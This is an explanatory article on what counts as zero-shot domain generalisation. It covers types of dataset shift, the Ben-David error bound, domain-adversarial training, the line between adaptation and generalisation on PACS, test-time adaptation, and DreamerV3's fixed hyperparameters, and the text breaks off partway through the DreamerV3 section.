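# What counts as zero-shot domain generalisation: retrained architectures, frozen models and the use of target-domain data

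## What is a domain, and what has "zero-shot" meant?

Zero-shot domain generalisation is the ability of a machine-learning system to work on a kind of data that contributed nothing to its training. An image classifier trained only on photographs has this ability, to some degree, if it can also classify drawings. A forecasting program has it if it can predict the sales of a shop whose figures were not in its training data. Engineers care about this because the data a system receives in use rarely match its training data, for example when a hospital replaces its scanner or a shop opens a branch in another country.

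Researchers use the phrase "zero-shot domain generalisation", or similar ones, for very different achievements. Some train the same network design from scratch in each of several domains, get good results in all of them, and report that the design generalises. Others train a network once and run it unchanged on a new kind of data. Still others adjust a trained network with some data from the new domain and also call this generalisation. Success of one kind is weak evidence for the others. Telling them apart requires defining a domain, listing what a system keeps when it moves to a new one, and tracing the several changes in the meaning of "zero-shot" since 2009.

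### Domains and the ways they differ

A domain is a joint distribution P(x, y), where x is an input (such as an image, an email or a patient's measurements) and y is its correct label. The distribution describes how often each pairing of input and label occurs in a particular body of data. Photographs and sketches of animals are two domains, and so are the X-ray archives of two hospitals. A model is trained on data from source domains and tested on data from a target domain.

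Current theory still uses this definition. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) gives the source and the target each a joint distribution. It lets the label vary for the same input, because real labels contain noise and depend on things the input leaves out. For example, two radiologists may read the same scan differently. *Generalization Analysis and Method for Domain Generalization* (2026) applies the same idea to whole sequences of inputs and outputs, for data that arrive in time order.

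A joint distribution splits into two factors, and it does so in two ways:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) · P(x) = P(x | y) · P(y)

Here P(x) is the distribution of inputs, P(y) is how common each label is, P(y | x) is how likely each label is for a given input, and P(x | y) is the distribution of inputs with a given label. Any of these can change between domains.

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes but the label for a given input does not. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, in the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of a classifier trained on photographs of cats and dogs and then tested on cartoons. The inputs are different, but a cartoon cat is still labelled a cat.

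Label frequencies can also change, which is called label shift or prior probability shift. Raschka, in *Machine Learning Q and AI*, describes a spam filter trained on a mailbox with 50 percent spam and then used where only 10 percent of messages are spam. The spam itself looks the same, but the filter still makes mistakes. Suppose a certain word occurs in 40 percent of spam and 10 percent of ordinary mail. A message with that word has an 80 percent chance of being spam in the training mailbox, but only a 31 percent chance in the real one. If the filter learned to discard such messages, most of those it now discards are legitimate.

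Concept shift is a change in the relation between input and label. For example, a program that converts the floor in an address into a height above the street should give different answers for "first floor" in New York and London. This limits any zero-shot method, because if nothing in the input reveals the city, a program that does not change will give the same answer in both places and be wrong in one of them.

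These names are less settled than they appear in textbooks. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, collected published definitions of covariate shift and found that they conflict. Some require P(y | x) to stay the same, one has it change, and others don't specify. They proposed choosing the term by the direction of causation, with "covariate shift" reserved for problems like credit card fraud, where the customer's behaviour determines the label, and "prior probability shift" used for problems like medical diagnosis, where the disease causes the symptoms. Usage still varied in 2023, when *Domain Generalization in Machine Learning Models for Wireless Communications*, a survey, listed four shifts, among them "conditional shift", a change in P(x | y), which Moreno-Torres and colleagues had called concept shift for problems of the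 diagnostic type. The cartoon cats show how one change can get two names. Only P(x) has changed if we start from the picture and ask which animal it shows, but P(x | y) has changed if we start from the word "cat" and ask what cats look like.

Researchers also disagree about how often both factors change at once. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such cases were rarer than the simple ones, and so hard that "we currently consider them impossible to solve". *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (2023) treats almost every real shift as an unknown mixture of covariate, label and concept shift. The later view seems better for settings like hospitals, where the patients, the rates of disease and the way staff record diagnoses can all differ at once. Success on one target domain is therefore weak evidence of success on the next, since usually nobody knows which mixture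 the method overcame.

TableShift also gives a handy definition of "unseen". It treats all the data as a weighted mixture of domains, and the training and test sets as mixtures with different weights. An unseen target domain has a training weight of zero. A domain with a small training weight and a large test weight also causes trouble, but it is milder because the training set includes some examples from that domain.

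### What a system keeps when it moves

A trained system has several parts, and someone moving it to a new domain can keep some and replace others. The architecture is the network's layers and how they connect. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as the learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each batch of examples. Preprocessing is anything done to the data before they reach the network, such as resizing images or rescaling numbers. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold what the system has learned.

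A fixed configuration keeps the same architecture and hyperparameters but trains new weights in every domain. This produces a separate model for each domain, trained on data from the domain it is tested in, and nothing one model learns carries over to the next. A frozen model also keeps the same weights across all domains.

Some methods fall between retraining a model and leaving it entirely frozen. In *Domain Generalization using Pretrained Models without Fine-tuning*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2022) left a pool of large image networks unchanged and trained only two small components on the source domains: an adapter, which translates the networks' outputs into the labels of the new task, and a selector, which decides how much weight to give each network for a given image. This cut the number of trainable parameters by about 99 percent. They were partly motivated by earlier evidence that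 training a whole network further can make it worse at handling new domains. Although the large networks are frozen, the system as a whole is not, because the adapter and selector had to be trained.

Pretraining is training on a large general collection of data, usually before anyone has decided on the final task. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set chosen for the task, which changes the weights. If that set comes from the target domain, fine-tuning is a form of domain adaptation. In-context data are examples or history from the target domain that the user gives a frozen model as part of its input. They don't change the weights, but they can strongly affect the output. In a transformer, the network design behind most current language models, this happens because a step called attention recalculates for each input how much each part of it should count.

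Target data can enter a forecast through preprocessing, which is easy to overlook. *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting*, a review by Chen and Wang (2026), describes one such method, reversible instance normalisation. It subtracts the input data's level and divides by their spread before the network forecasts, then restores both afterwards. The rule is the same in every domain and the weights never change, but the level and spread come from the target series. The procedure can therefore be fixed while target data still shape each prediction.

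### Zero examples of a class

A "shot" is a training example, and "zero-shot" first described classes that had none. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, anticipated systems that could attempt a problem from a specification, with few examples or none. A year later, Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues gave the idea its lasting name in *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, where a classifier must "predict novel values of Y that were omitted from the training set".

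It can do so because it learns properties instead of names. In their illustration, five yes-or-no questions ask whether an animal has fur, has a tail, breathes under water, eats meat and moves slowly, so a dog is 1, 1, 0, 1, 0. The system learns to predict the answers from the input, and a separate table, which includes animals missing from the training data, matches the answers to a name. If the system correctly predicts "furry" and "has a tail", it has a fair chance of answering "dog" without having trained on a picture of one.

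In the experiment, nine people thought about 60 words while a scanner recorded their brain activity. For each person, the team trained the system on 58 words, then asked it to match each scan for the other two words to the right one. With a table of 218 properties, which people had filled in by answering questions such as "can you hold it?", the system was right 80.9 percent of the time on average. With a table computed from which words occur together in text, it was right 69.7 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent. The test words were new, but each person's test scans came from the same experiment as the training scans, so the domain did not change.

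### Zero examples from a dataset

The "zero" in "zero-shot" later came to mean no labelled examples from the test dataset, rather than no examples of the test classes. OpenAI's *CLIP*, which describes the image-and-text model of that name, traces this change. In 2013 Richard Socher's group at Stanford could recognise two classes that were missing from its training images, which is zero-shot in the 2009 sense. In 2016 Ang Li and co-workers at Facebook's AI laboratory used text from the web to reach what OpenAI calls "zero-shot transfer to several existing computer vision classification datasets". CLIP did this on a far larger scale, training on 400 million pairs of images and captions from the internet. It classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each candidate class and picking the closest match. OpenAI tested it on more than 30 existing datasets. Many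 of the training captions must have mentioned cats, but CLIP was not trained on the labelled examples of the test datasets.

Work on depth estimation, the task of judging from a single image how far away things are, had made a similar move in 2019. The task has no classes, so the older sense could not apply. *Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ranftl, Lasinger and colleagues, 2019) introduced a test called "zero-shot cross-dataset transfer", which measures a trained model, without fine-tuning, on "other datasets that were never seen during training". The paper used five training sets, one built from 3D films, and six test sets, including street scenes, indoor rooms and computer-generated film. The researchers chose this test because testing on a held-back portion of the training data rewards a model for learning the quirks of that data.

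This result needs two qualifications. First, stereo films do not give distances in metres, so training aligns the scale and offset of the predictions and the ground truth before comparing them. Only the relative layout of a scene transfers. Second, a new dataset is not necessarily a new domain. Ranftl and colleagues note that an earlier study's test data closely resembled half of its training collection, since both were indoor recordings from depth cameras. The term "zero-shot" covers such cases as well as real changes of scene.

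### One phrase, several rules

Maniyar, Joseph and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Shot Domain Generalization*, introduced the phrase "zero-shot domain generalisation", as far as they knew, for a harder version of domain generalisation. Ordinary domain generalisation trains a model on several source domains and tests it on a new domain with the same classes. In their version the classes change too, so the model is tested on new classes of object in a new style.

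Their method uses an idea from 2009. Each class name has a word vector, a list of numbers computed from the words that appear near it in text, so related words have vectors that lie close together. Training moves the network's representation of an image towards the vector of its label, and at test time the system picks the class whose vector is nearest to that representation. Few suitable datasets existed, so they mostly created domains by rotating ordinary images in steps of 15 degrees, from 0 to 75. They held one angle at a time out of training, along with some of the classes.

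The Fashion-MNIST experiment, which uses small grey pictures of clothing, held out two classes at a time. The scores suggest a choice between just those two, so guessing should give about 50 percent. The best method reached 92.5 percent on T-shirt and sandal, 89.5 on sandal and shirt, and 89.0 on T-shirt and boot, all pairs of a top and footwear. On sandal and boot it reached only 52.7, while the same method without word vectors reached 64.3. The word vectors seem to have done little to distinguish two kinds of footwear, although the experiment does not isolate the cause. Adding word vectors to plain training on the pooled source data also lowered the score for three of the four pairs. Rotation is a mild domain change, so this is an early test of the problem and does little to solve it.

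"Zero-shot domain adaptation" follows a different rule. In *Adversarial Learning for Zero-shot Domain Adaptation*, Wang and Jiang (2020) wanted a classifier for coloured digits but had only grey digits to train on, along with letters in both grey and colour. They trained a pair of image generators to produce matching grey and coloured letters, measured how the internal representations of the two differ, and required a second pair of generators, for digits, to show the same difference. The second pair could then generate coloured digits to replace the missing data. The method assumes that going from grey to colour changes letters and digits in the same way.

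Whether the target domain supplied data depends on how a domain is defined. Wang and Jiang define it by the inputs alone and assign the labels to a separate "task", so they describe the coloured letters as coming from the same target domain as the coloured digits. On that reading, the system received plenty of target-domain data but no examples for the task of interest. Under the joint definition, coloured digits with digit labels form a separate distribution, and the system received no data from it. The experiment is the same under both definitions, so it makes sense to check which target data a zero-shot paper used before asking whether it used any.

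Later papers use the term both more broadly and more narrowly. Li and colleagues describe all of domain generalisation as "zero-shot transferring knowledge from seen to unseen domains". The word is redundant in this sense, because every method that trains on source domains and uses no target data would qualify. Qiao, Zhao and colleagues, in *Zero-Shot Domain Generalisation via Prompt-Driven Feature Refinement* (presented at the computer vision conference WACV in 2026), restrict it to methods that use no source data, no target data and no training. They point out that earlier work under the name "zero-shot DG" still trained on source domains, and by their rule the method of Maniyar and colleagues would not qualify.

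Their own method starts from a pretrained model of the CLIP type. A language model lists visual styles and settings, then describes each class in each of them, as in "a pencil sketch of a bicycle". The image-and-text model turns these descriptions into vectors. The method keeps the components that agree with the plain description of the class and vary little from one style to another, and classifies images with those components only. No weights change. The "no data" claim needs qualifying, because although nobody collected a source set for the method, the pretrained model had already been trained on a much larger set of images. The instruction to the language model also mentions paintings and sketches as examples of a domain. Both are standard test domains in this field, so the prompt includes a little information about the likely shift.

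### Two conditions in forecasting

Forecasting cannot follow Qiao and colleagues' rule, because a forecaster needs the history of the series it is predicting, and that history is target data. Chen and Wang therefore define zero-shot forecasting as "prediction without target-specific parameter estimation". The pretrained model takes the history as input and returns a forecast, and its weights stay the same. Chen and Wang treat whether the target series was absent from pretraining as "a separate evaluation consideration".

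Leaving a model's weights unchanged is a separate condition from keeping the target series out of its pretraining. Chen and Wang's running example is a small panel of inflation, output growth and a short-term interest rate. Suppose the task is to forecast it for one country in 2025. Forecaster A is a pretrained model whose training data happened to include a public database with that country's figures up to the end of 2025. The user gives it the record up to December 2024 and reads off the forecast without changing any weights. A has not been re-estimated, but it may be repeating answers it absorbed in pretraining. Forecaster B was pretrained only on electricity demand and shop sales, and the user fine-tunes it on the country's record up to December 2024 before asking for 2025. In forecasting usage A is zero-shot and B is not, although only B certainly had to predict figures it had not been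 given.

Exclusion can also be partial. Chen and Wang are concerned about models that have had access to the outcomes they must predict, or to other information that was unavailable when the forecast was due. They do not count pretraining on related series, or on an earlier stretch of the target series, as leakage in itself. For example, a model that forecasts 2025 may have trained on the country's figures up to 2019 without having had access to the 2025 outcomes. One safeguard they recommend is to score models on outcomes that became available only after the documented end of their training data.

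## How does domain generalisation differ from domain adaptation?

Domain adaptation uses data from the target domain to change a model, whereas domain generalisation uses only data from the source domains. In a typical experiment, the two differ only by a set of unlabelled images from the target domain. Researchers in both fields use the same datasets, network designs and training methods, so a method's name is a poor guide to whether an experiment involved adaptation or generalisation.

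### What each setup may train on

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, presented DomainBed, a software test bed that runs many methods on seven image collections under the same conditions. They compare learning setups by listing the data that each may use. In their notation, Lᵈ means labelled examples from domain d, and Uᵈ means inputs from domain d without labels. If the source domains have the numbers 1 to n, the target domain is n+1. These are six of their nine setups:

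| Setup | Data for training | Inputs at test time |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised learning | L¹ | U¹ |
| Semi-supervised learning | L¹, U¹ | U¹ |
| Multitask learning | L¹, …, Lⁿ | U¹, …, Uⁿ |
| Transfer learning | U¹, …, Uⁿ, Lⁿ⁺¹ | Uⁿ⁺¹ |
| Domain adaptation | L¹, …, Lⁿ, Uⁿ⁺¹ | Uⁿ⁺¹ |
| Domain generalisation | L¹, …, Lⁿ | Uⁿ⁺¹ |

The last two rows have the same source data and test, and differ only in Uⁿ⁺¹, the unlabelled target inputs, which domain adaptation may use during training. If the target domain is sketches, a training algorithm can learn from Uⁿ⁺¹ that the new images are line drawings without colour, but not which of them show dogs. Without Uⁿ⁺¹, the designer has to assume that some regularity in the source domains will also hold in the target domain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call such assumptions untestable.

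Researchers disagree about whether domain adaptation can include labelled target data. The table covers unsupervised domain adaptation, which uses target inputs without labels. *Deeper, Broader and Artier Domain Generalization* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2017) uses "domain adaptation" for methods with either labelled or unlabelled target data. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, defines transfer learning as having labelled target data, domain adaptation as having unlabelled target data, and domain generalisation as having none. In all three sources, domain generalisation trains without any target data, which is the condition that matters for a zero-shot claim.

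The table does not cover pretraining. *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (Teterwak, Saito and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as pretraining, then fine-tuning on the source domains, then testing on the target domain. L¹ to Lⁿ are only the fine-tuning data. Most DomainBed experiments start from a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. A model can therefore satisfy the last row of the table even if its pretraining data included images like those in the target domain.

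### A bound on the target error

The theory that connects source and target performance comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They consider yes-or-no classification and a fixed family of classifiers, such as all the classifiers that one network design can produce. For any classifier h in the family, they prove an upper limit on its error in the target domain. Leaving out one term, it is:

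ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ

Here ε_T(h) is the error of h in the target domain and ε_S(h) is its error in the source domain. The divergence d(S, T) measures the difference between the two domains' inputs that this family of classifiers can detect. The last term, λ, is the combined source and target error of the best joint classifier, the one in the family that minimises this sum. The omitted term accounts for estimating the divergence from a limited sample and shrinks as the sample grows.

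Two classifiers from the family may disagree at different rates on source and target inputs. The divergence is twice the largest gap between those rates for any pair. A difference between the domains that doesn't affect any classifier's predictions therefore doesn't add to the divergence.

The proof has three steps. Call the best joint classifier h\*.

1. On a target input, h can be wrong only if h\* is wrong or if h and h\* disagree. The target error of h is therefore at most the target error of h\* plus the rate at which the two disagree in the target domain.
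2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher than the rate at which they disagree in the source domain.
3. In the source domain, h and h\* can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement is at most the sum of their source errors.

Adding these up leaves the source error of h, half the divergence, and the two errors of h\*, which together are λ.

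Suppose a classifier has a source error of 5 percent, λ is 4 percent and half the divergence is 10 percent. The target error is then at most 5 + 4 + 10 = 19 percent. If half the divergence is 60 percent, the limit rises to 69 percent, which is useless for a yes-or-no task because random guessing gives an error of 50 percent. The theorem gives only an upper limit, so the actual error may be lower.

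The divergence is useful because researchers can estimate it from unlabelled data. Ben-David and colleagues do this for a closely related measure by marking every source input 0 and every target input 1, then training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier's error rate is e, the estimate is 2(1 − 2e). This is 0 when the classifier does no better than guessing (e = 0.5) and reaches its maximum of 2 when it makes no errors.

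The bound therefore motivates alignment. A designer can reduce the first term by training on labelled source data. The raw inputs of the two domains are fixed, but a network first converts each input into features, the internal numbers from which it makes its prediction. If the network learns features that look the same in both domains, the classifier can no longer separate the domains and the second term falls.

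The third term, λ, is harder to control. *Robust Domain Adaptation* (2020) points out that nobody can compute it in practice, because it depends on the target labels. It also changes with the features. A network can make two domains look alike by discarding the information that distinguishes them, but some of that information may be needed to recognise the classes. If so, λ rises unnoticed as the second term falls.

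### Domain-adversarial training, step by step

Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, turned the bound into a training method, usually called DANN (domain-adversarial neural network). It trains on labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples. A feature extractor converts each input into features, a label classifier predicts the class from those features, and a domain classifier predicts from the same features whether the input came from the source or the target. The domain classifier does the same job as the separating classifier that Ben-David and colleagues used to measure divergence, but in DANN the feature extractor is trained to make it fail.

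With m source examples and m′ target examples, the objective is:

E = (1/m) Σ L_y − w · [ (1/m) Σ L_d(source) + (1/m′) Σ L_d(target) ]

L_y is the loss of the label classifier, which is high when the classifier gives the correct class a low probability. L_d is the corresponding loss of the domain classifier. The weight w sets how much alignment counts compared with accuracy on the source. Training adjusts the feature extractor and the label classifier to make E small, and the domain classifier to make E large. Because L_d has a minus sign, the domain classifier raises E by becoming more accurate, while the extractor lowers E partly by making the domain classifier less accurate. Training looks for a balance point between these aims, called a saddle point.

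One round of training goes as follows:

1. The feature extractor processes a source example and a target example.
2. The label classifier predicts the class of the source example. The target example has no label, so it skips this step.
3. The domain classifier guesses the origin of both examples.
4. The training algorithm works backwards from the two losses to the weights that caused them. It changes the label classifier to predict classes better and the domain classifier to guess origins better. It changes the feature extractor to make the class easier to predict and the origin harder to guess.

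The last step needs a workaround, because standard software changes every weight in the direction that reduces the loss. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, a 2014 paper that came before the full account of DANN, put a "gradient reversal layer" between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. The layer passes features forward unchanged, but on the way back it flips the sign of the gradient, which determines the direction in which each weight changes. The domain classifier therefore improves while the extractor learns features that make the classifier's task harder, and ordinary software can train both in one pass. After training, only the extractor and the label classifier make predictions.

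Ganin and colleagues first tested DANN on an artificial problem with two interlocking half-moons of points, one for each class. The source had 150 points per class. The target was a fresh, unlabelled sample of the same shape, rotated by 35 degrees. An ordinary network with 15 hidden units classified the source points correctly but got some of the target points wrong. DANN, with the same design, classified every point in both samples correctly. The problem suits DANN because the two classes are equally common in both domains.

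### When alignment hurts

Alignment can do damage when the classes are not equally common in the two domains. The spam filter in the earlier example moved from a mailbox with 50 percent spam to one with 10 percent. If it sorted the training mailbox perfectly, it would also sort the real mailbox perfectly without alignment, because the kinds of message are the same.

Suppose training makes the features of the two mailboxes match exactly, while the filter still sorts the training mailbox perfectly. The filter's decision depends only on the features, so it must flag 50 percent of the messages in both mailboxes. But only 10 percent of the real messages are spam, so the filter wrongly flags at least 40 of every 100 real messages. The feature extractor matched the mailboxes by giving these ordinary messages the features of spam.

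Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) proved in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this trade-off affects every method that learns features common to both domains, if the label frequencies differ. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift* (2020) quantifies it. If the features match perfectly and the source error is zero, the target error is at least half the Jensen-Shannon divergence (a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are) between the two domains' label frequencies. This holds however the features were learned.

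Equal frequencies do not remove the danger entirely. Zhao and colleagues also built an example in which the features match and the source error is low, but the target error is still high because the features of each class change between domains. For instance, an extractor could place the target's dogs where the source's cats are and the target's cats where the source's dogs are. The domain classifier could not distinguish the two collections because it has no information about classes. One response is to align each class separately, as a variant called class-conditional DANN does. This is simple when every domain has labels, but with an unlabelled target the method would first have to guess the labels.

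### The same method on either side of the line

Ganin and colleagues designed DANN for domain adaptation, to align a source domain with an unlabelled target. DomainBed runs it as a domain generalisation method, using one batch of labelled examples from each source domain at each training step and nothing from the target. Suppose the sources are photographs, paintings and cartoons, and the target is sketches. DANN then trains a domain classifier to predict which of the three sources an image came from, and a feature extractor to make that prediction harder, without using any sketches.

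Almost the same code can serve both domain generalisation and domain adaptation. In an appendix, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz explain that DomainBed can test unsupervised domain adaptation if a developer extends the training function to accept a batch of unlabelled examples from the test domain. The feature extractor, domain classifier and reversed gradient can stay the same. The category of an experiment therefore depends on which data are used for alignment, not on the use of alignment itself.

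Source-only alignment is common. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) studies when it works, and *Discriminative Domain-Invariant Adversarial Network for Deep Domain Generalization* (2021) uses target data only for testing. Teterwak and colleagues also list DANN among the standard approaches to domain generalisation. A reader who finds "DANN" in a results table still has to check which batches it was trained on.

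Alignment is harder to justify in domain generalisation than in domain adaptation. In adaptation, it uses unlabelled target data to reduce the divergence between the source and the actual target, which is a term in Ben-David and colleagues' bound. With only source data, it can reduce only the divergences among the sources, and the bound doesn't guarantee that sketches will then align with photographs, paintings and cartoons. The designer assumes that whatever three known styles have in common, a fourth will share. DomainBed gives little evidence for this assumption, since neither DANN nor any other method tested there beat ordinary pooled training (ERM) by more than a point on average.

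Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is a simple method with no alignment step, but an experiment that uses it is still domain adaptation if the training data includes a few hundred labelled sketches and the test is on sketches.

### Grades of access, counted on one dataset

There are several steps between having no target data and having plenty, and the PACS dataset makes them easy to count. It contains photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches of seven classes: dog, elephant, giraffe, guitar, horse, house and person. Li, Yang and colleagues created it as a harder test than the existing benchmarks, which mostly compared photographs with other photographs. Researchers still use it, for example in *One-Step Generalization Ratio Guided Optimization for Domain Generalization* (2026).

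*Robust Domain Generalization for Multi-modal Object Recognition* (2024) reports 1,670 photographs, 2,048 art paintings, 2,344 cartoons and 3,929 sketches, a total of 9,991 images. When sketches are the target, the three source domains supply 6,062 labelled images. The table shows what each level of access adds. Its numbers for in-context data and for a few labels are examples, and a researcher can choose others.

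| Access to the target domain | Sketches the system may use | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Domain generalisation |
| A text description | 0, but the system receives words such as "a sketch of a dog" | Domain generalisation or zero-shot classification |
| Unlabelled inputs during training | Up to 3,929, without labels | Unsupervised domain adaptation |
| Unlabelled inputs at test time | Up to 3,929, without labels, in batches or all at once | Test-time adaptation |
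| In-context data | 7 with labels, one per class, as part of the input to a frozen model | In-context learning |
| A few labels | 35 with labels, five per class, for training | Semi-supervised or few-shot domain adaptation |
| Many labels | About 3,140 with labels, keeping the other 790 or so for the test | Supervised training in the target domain |

These are upper limits, and an experiment may use fewer images. DomainBed splits every domain 80/20. It trains on the larger part of each source domain, about 4,850 of the 6,062 source images in total, and uses the smaller parts to choose hyperparameters. It also tests on only 80 percent of the sketches, about 3,140. The other 790 or so are not used in training, but one of DomainBed's three methods for choosing hyperparameters uses their labels, which is another way target data can enter an experiment.

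The second grade is easy to miss because it involves no images. A user who types "a sketch of a dog" has told the system what kind of shift to expect, and Qiao and colleagues did so in part with their prompt. A system in the first grade has to handle the shift without that information.

The order of the grades is only approximate. The same unlabelled sketches can be used during training or at test time. Seven labelled sketches in a prompt may help more than thousands of unlabelled ones, because they show which drawings go with which class. The amount and kind of target data both matter, so a paper needs to report both.

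Ben-David and colleagues analysed what a few labels add. Their example is a new email user who has marked a handful of messages as spam, while the provider has a large labelled collection from other users. They train a classifier to minimise a weighted average of the two errors:

α · (error on target examples) + (1 − α) · (error on source examples)

The classifier ignores the new user's labels at α = 0 and everyone else's at α = 1. The weighted average can differ from the true target error by at most (1 − α) times the sum of half the divergence and λ. Increasing α reduces the effect of the difference between the domains, but makes the result depend more on a handful of examples from the new user. In their experiments on sentiment classification, intermediate weights worked better than using only one source of labels or counting every example equally.

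Li, Yang and colleagues treat the accuracy of a model trained on many labelled images from the target domain, such as sketches, as an upper limit. They measure a benchmark's difficulty by how far a model trained only on the source domains falls short of that limit. But the limit is not strict, because Teterwak and colleagues found that on images the pretrained model already matched well to their labels, domain generalisation methods sometimes did better than a model trained on the target domain.

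Li, Yang and colleagues included sketches in PACS partly because sketches are scarcer than photographs, which creates a real need to generalise from other domains. But sketches are the largest of the four domains in PACS, with 39 percent of the images. An adaptation method tested on sketches therefore has far more target data than it would in the situation the benchmark was meant to represent.

### Where does test-time adaptation belong?

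Test-time adaptation updates a trained model using unlabelled test inputs. *Generalized Incremental Learning under Concept Drift across Evolving Data Streams* (2025) divides it into two types. Test-time training adds a label-free task to the original training, such as predicting how far an image has been rotated, and continues training the model on that task with the test images. Fully test-time adaptation does not change the original training, so it works on any pretrained model.

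Methods also differ in when they adapt. *DOME* (2026), which proposes a method of this kind, describes two forms. The online form adapts once on each batch as it arrives, while the offline form adapts on the complete unlabelled test set and then classifies it. On PACS, the offline form could use all 3,929 sketches before making its final prediction for any of them.

Some researchers do not count methods that adapt to target data at deployment as domain generalisation. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026), a review of object detection across domains, reserves the term for cases with no target data "at training or deployment". Li, Yang and colleagues took the same position in 2017, calling domain generalisation a zero-shot problem because the test on the target domain follows immediately, "with no further learning".

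Others report test-time adaptation as domain generalisation. *Training-Free Test-Time Adaptation with Brownian Distance Covariance in Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives its results under the heading "Domain Generalization" and compares its method, TaTa, with CoOp and CoCoOp, which trained on labelled ImageNet images. TaTa did better on average on the datasets that differ from ImageNet, but it had unlabelled images from the test domain, which CoOp and CoCoOp did not. The result shows that unlabelled images from the test domain can be more useful than labelled source images. It does not show that TaTa generalises better to an unseen domain.

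Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's definition can support either side. Their table limits what a method may use for training, and it lists the unlabelled target inputs under testing. A method that learns from those inputs only once testing has begun arguably keeps to the rule. In discussing how domain generalisation might progress, they also see promise in algorithms that adapt at test time.

The strict view has its own difficulty, because every model receives some target data at deployment, namely the input it has to classify. *Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization in Medical Image Segmentation* (2025) separates its method from domain adaptation and test-time adaptation because those two use target data to adapt the model. But before making a prediction, its method adjusts the brightness values of each target image so that their distribution matches the source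 images. As with the rescaling of time series before a forecast, the weights stay fixed but target data still affect the prediction, here one image at a time.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz cite a 2011 paper by Gilles Blanchard, Gyemin Lee and Clayton Scott for the basic setup of domain generalisation. The classifiers in the 2011 paper take two inputs, an example and a summary of the dataset it came from. The domain of a test example is unknown, so the method estimates the summary from that single example.

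A more useful dividing line is whether the prediction for one target image depends on other target images. By this test, the brightness adjustment and the 2011 method both count as domain generalisation, since they would make the same prediction for a sketch with or without other sketches. Online and offline test-time adaptation do not, because their prediction for a sketch depends on which sketches came with it or before it. Their scores can therefore change with batch size and image order. An offline score also assumes that the user can wait until all the images have arrived, which is possible for a hospital that processes a day's scans overnight but not for an emergency department.

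The distinction also helps explain some uses of "zero-shot". *DOME* pretrains on 25 domains and holds out 16 others to measure what it calls "zero-shot generalization". Test-time adaptation then uses unlabelled images from the test domain, so "zero-shot" describes the pretraining and not the whole procedure.

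## If one architecture is retrained in every domain, what has generalised?

The examples so far apply a trained model to a new domain. Researchers also claim generality for a fixed configuration that they use to train a new model in each domain. If the results are good in every domain, nobody has to search for new settings when the problem changes, which saves a lot of work.

The best-known case is DreamerV3, a reinforcement learning algorithm. In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions bring rewards, such as points in a game. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025), in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, ran DreamerV3 with one set of hyperparameters on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari games, simulated robots, 3D mazes and Minecraft. They use "domain" loosely, to mean a benchmark. Two of the eight consist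 of Atari games, one allowing 200 million frames of play and the other 400,000. Two others share the same 20 robot tasks, but the agent receives sensor readings in one and camera images in the other.

### Why one setting rarely works everywhere

Good hyperparameter settings in reinforcement learning seldom carry over from one task to another. *On the consistency of hyper-parameter selection in value-based deep reinforcement learning* (2024) reports that hyperparameters that do well in some Atari games do poorly in others. For example, the ranking of batch sizes (the number of examples a network processes before each update) by performance in Kangaroo is roughly the reverse of the ranking in Gopher.

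One cause is that the numbers an agent must predict differ enormously in size from task to task. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), the preprint of the same work, reports that DreamerV3 scores about 20 points in Pong and about 1.55 million in Atlantis. If an algorithm changes its weights in proportion to its errors, a setting that works in one of these games can make training very slow or unstable in the other.

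DreamerV3 has three networks. A world model compresses each observation into a short code and learns to predict the code and reward that follow an action. A critic estimates the agent's expected future reward, and an actor chooses the actions. The actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model generates. Several techniques keep this training stable across tasks.

Symlog deals with quantities of very different size. It is a kind of logarithm that also works for zero and negative numbers:

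symlog(x) = sign(x) · ln(|x| + 1)

The symlog function turns 20 into 3.0 and 1,553,222 into 14.3, but barely changes small numbers (0.1 becomes 0.095). DreamerV3 applies it to numerical inputs such as a robot's joint readings. For rewards and returns (the total reward from some point onwards), it uses a related method in which the network spreads probability over bins whose values grow exponentially, then predicts the probability-weighted average of those values. Training corrects only the probabilities, so the size of a reward doesn't affect the size of the correction.

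DreamerV3 normalises returns to balance reward against exploration. The actor receives a bonus for varying its actions, with a weight fixed at 0.0003. Without normalisation, this bonus would hardly count in a game with returns in the thousands, and the agent would stop exploring too early. DreamerV3 therefore divides returns by max(1, S), where S is the gap between their 5th and 95th percentiles, smoothed over time. When S is below 1, it leaves returns unchanged, because scaling them up would mostly magnify noise. The bonus then counts for more, and the agent keeps exploring while rewards are rare.

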